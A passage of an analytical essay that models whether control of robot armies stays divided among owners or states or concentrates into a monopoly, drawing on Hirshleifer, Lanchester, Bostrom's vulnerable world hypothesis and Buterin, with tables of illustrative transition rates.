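| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |

Suppose two owners divide each year's income in proportion to their chances of winning, and each spends the same share of their income on new robots, which last a year. One owner starts twice as strong as the other. If *k* is 0.5, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 to 1 after a year and 1.2 to 1 after two. If *k* is 1, it stays at 2 to 1. If *k* is 2, it grows to 4 to 1 after a year, 16 to 1 after two, and 256 to 1 after three. In this example, force stays divided only if *k* is no greater than 1.

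The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) reached a similar conclusion from a fuller model in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. He defined anarchy as any system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Examples in the book version include international struggles for resources, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals. Each participant divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them, and the result can be quite stable.

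Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low enough *k*) and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may turn into a hierarchy or into a formless scramble in which nobody holds territory, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

The second condition limits how many owners there can be. If an effective robot army costs at least a tenth of the owners' combined income, no more than ten can afford one, even if they start out equal. The actual minimum cost is certainly more than a household could pay alone, and it might be high, since an independent owner may need chip factories as well as robots.

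Nobody knows what *k* would be for robot armies. One reason to expect a high value is a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1916, in which every unit can fire at every enemy. In this model, 200 units facing 100 of equal quality destroy them and have about 173 left. Networked drones over open ground could come close to meeting the model's firing condition. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect a low value, because a few surviving warheads can deter a country many times stronger.

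Taking strong defences into account partly supports Buterin. If defending a position triples a side's strength, then at *k* = 5 an attacker with twice as many robots as the defender has a 12% chance of winning, and one with four times as many has an 81% chance. Strong defences would therefore protect owners with roughly similar numbers of robots from one another, but not a village with ten robots from a state with a million.

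The size of the society may matter too. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models families that accumulate power over many generations and fight over resources. He uses a different formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength rather than the ratio, so a side with 20 against 10 is much more likely to win than one with 2 against 1. Power can end up shared equally, held by a small group or held by one dictator, depending partly on how equal the families were at first. Competition helps to keep power equal in small societies, but in large ones it concentrates power, which always ends up with a few families if nothing checks the competition. Families that fall behind also have less reason to keep trying. If he is right, giving every citizen of a large society an equal robot would not keep them equal unless something also checked the competition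 between them.

### Alliances, mergers and luck

Weaker owners can protect themselves by joining forces. If three owners hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's armed machines, the smaller two have 60% between them. At *k* = 5 they would beat the largest about 88% of the time, so decisive weapons strengthen an alliance as well as a dominant owner. This protection largely disappears once one owner has more than half of the machines.

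History has examples of both outcomes. European states combined against Spain, France and Germany in turn, and none of the three conquered the continent for long. In China, seven large states fought one another for more than two centuries until Qin, the strongest, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Qin had encouraged quarrels among them and bribed their ministers. The Qin dynasty collapsed within fifteen years, but another dynasty soon reunited the country.

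Unequal rivals don't always fight to the end. In a model by Agastya and McAfee (2006), a side must win a series of battles to win the war. The two sides either fight until one loses everything or stop fighting, depending on what each expects the other to do. That leaves some room for treaties, though both sides fight harder as one of them gets close to losing.

Owners can also give up their independence voluntarily. In 1984 an American court settlement split the telephone monopoly AT&T into a long-distance company and seven regional ones. By the end of 2006, with regulators' permission, mergers had reduced the seven to three, and one of the three had bought the old parent company and taken its name.

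Luck alone can undo an equal distribution. If a large number of people started with identical robots and each person's wealth rose or fell at random, typically by about 20% a year, the luckiest 1% would own about 37% of the wealth after a century. Equal ownership can also end because people sell what they were given. In 1992 Russia began to give its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them for cash, and by the end of the decade a handful of businessmen, helped by rigged auctions, controlled much of the country's oil and metals.

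Governments can slow the concentration of ownership with competition law, inheritance taxes or shares that people may not sell. But a government strong enough to enforce those rules on every owner of robots probably has a monopoly of force already. So distributed ownership within a country seems to require first dividing command over the state's own machines.

### The case for a single power

The most serious objection to distributed force is that a great many people might be killed while it lasts. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default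 condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning glass wouldn't work for long, and somebody would always want to set off an explosion. The risk rises with the number of people who have access. If each person has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk is 0.001% with ten people and 63% with a million. So AI that could design a plague would be far more dangerous in every home than in five guarded laboratories.

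Distribution among states has a different problem. If whoever strikes first wins, even a government that wants peace has reason to attack before its rival does. During the Cold War, submarines helped prevent this because they could survive a first strike. Bostrom names AI and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might bring the danger back. In the simulations of *War or peace?*, even a small percentage of people who seek to dominate can also gradually drive everyone else into war, because peaceful people learn to copy them.

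Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. In one version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. He accepts that one dominant superpower could provide the governance. He also lists the drawbacks, including that a captured world government might never let anyone try a better system. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

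Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis may be false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that would make the world this vulnerable are extremely unlikely, and he thinks many positions lie between the two. He also notes that a pathogen's danger depends on how well people's immune systems can fight it, so better defences can make the world less vulnerable.

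Buterin replies that the danger often comes from the central power itself. He thinks armies are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own armies from safety rules. A single world power would have no rival to race against, but nobody could stop it from making a terrible mistake.

The most practical answer is to distribute ownership of some technologies but not others. A million people can own farm robots without owning machines that make viruses. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs a machine at home. He also discusses surveillance systems that work only if several independent bodies consent. His argument justifies strict control over a short list of weapons, but not giving one person all the farm robots or even all the tanks.

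The short list could grow after every attack. Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support extreme surveillance if a few great cities had been destroyed. A frightened population could then end the distribution of force by handing everything to a protector. Buterin also fears this outcome.

### Which would last longer?

Suppose the world can be in only two conditions, distributed force or monopoly. Each year, distribution has a chance *a* of turning into monopoly, and monopoly has a chance *b* of turning back. In the long run, the share of time the world spends under monopoly is

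*a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose distributed ownership has a 1% chance each year of turning into a monopoly, and a monopoly has a 0.1% chance each year of turning back into distributed ownership. Distribution then lasts 100 years on average and monopoly lasts 1,000, so in the long run the world spends about 91% of its time in monopoly. If the two chances are equal, the world spends half its time in each, however high or low they are.

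| Distribution becomes monopoly, per year | Monopoly becomes distribution, per year | Chance of monopoly after 100 years, starting from distribution | Long-run share of time under monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The first two rows have the same long-run share but would be very different for people alive today. Making distribution ten times more durable would greatly benefit the next few generations, even if monopoly also became ten times more durable. The last row shows that if monopoly never ends, the world will eventually get stuck in it, no matter how rarely distribution fails.

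There is no good evidence for any of these rates. Rich democracies provide a rough check on the 1% figure, since they divide command between elected politicians, courts and officers. Przeworski and Limongi found in 1997 that democracies above a certain income, roughly that of Argentina in 1975, had survived 736 country-years without a collapse. If the chance of collapse were 1% a year, the odds against that record would have been about 1,600 to one. Soldiers have since overthrown a richer democracy in Thailand, but the rate still looks lower than 1%. But all of those countries had human armies, and a plotter with obedient robots would face much less resistance.

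The rate at which monopoly reverts to distributed ownership, *b*, is easy to overestimate, because when one ruler falls, another may take sole control of the machines. If a ruler had a 0.4% chance of falling each year and only one fall in four led to divided control, *b* would be 0.1% a year.

The model also keeps both rates constant. A monopolist who used his first decades to strengthen his hold on power would lower *b* over time. A distributed world could lower its own rate of failure with better defences and older, more trusted institutions, or that rate could jump when somebody invented a decisive weapon. The rates would probably also affect each other, since a dictatorship next to free countries has more to fear than one that rules the world.

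Most importantly for Bostrom's argument, the model omits the possibility that civilisation ends. To take invented figures, if distributed force carried a 0.2% yearly risk of destroying civilisation and monopoly carried 0.02%, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving about 350 years under distributed force and about 3,500 under monopoly. A reckless ruler could make monopoly the riskier of the two. But someone who thinks the figures are about right might prefer a lasting monopoly, unless they expect a cruel ruler.

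The rates in the following table are judgements from the cases above, not measurements.

| Arrangement | How it fails | How often | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income claims | The government cuts or cancels the payments | Often, even in democracies | Easily while elections decide who commands the army, hardly at all afterwards |
| Votes in firms | Founders or officials gather the votes, or the state seizes the firm | Often | By courts or new laws, if the army obeys them |
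| Personal possession | People sell their machines, fall behind or lose them to the army | Probably within decades without rules against it | Hard once a few owners are far ahead |
| Rival firms under one army | The firms merge, or somebody captures the army | Mergers are common, coups in rich democracies rare | Governments can split firms, but may not be able to undo a robot coup |
| Rival states | One conquers or outgrows the others, or they destroy one another | Rarely, so far | Conquests have usually broken up, but mass death is irreversible |
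| Divided command | The key holders collude, or somebody retrains the machines or builds others | Unknown for robot armies | Very hard, because the winner can rewrite the rules |
| Monopoly of force | The machines fail, insiders take over, or outsiders win a war | Unknown, perhaps very rarely | Power may simply pass to another monopolist |
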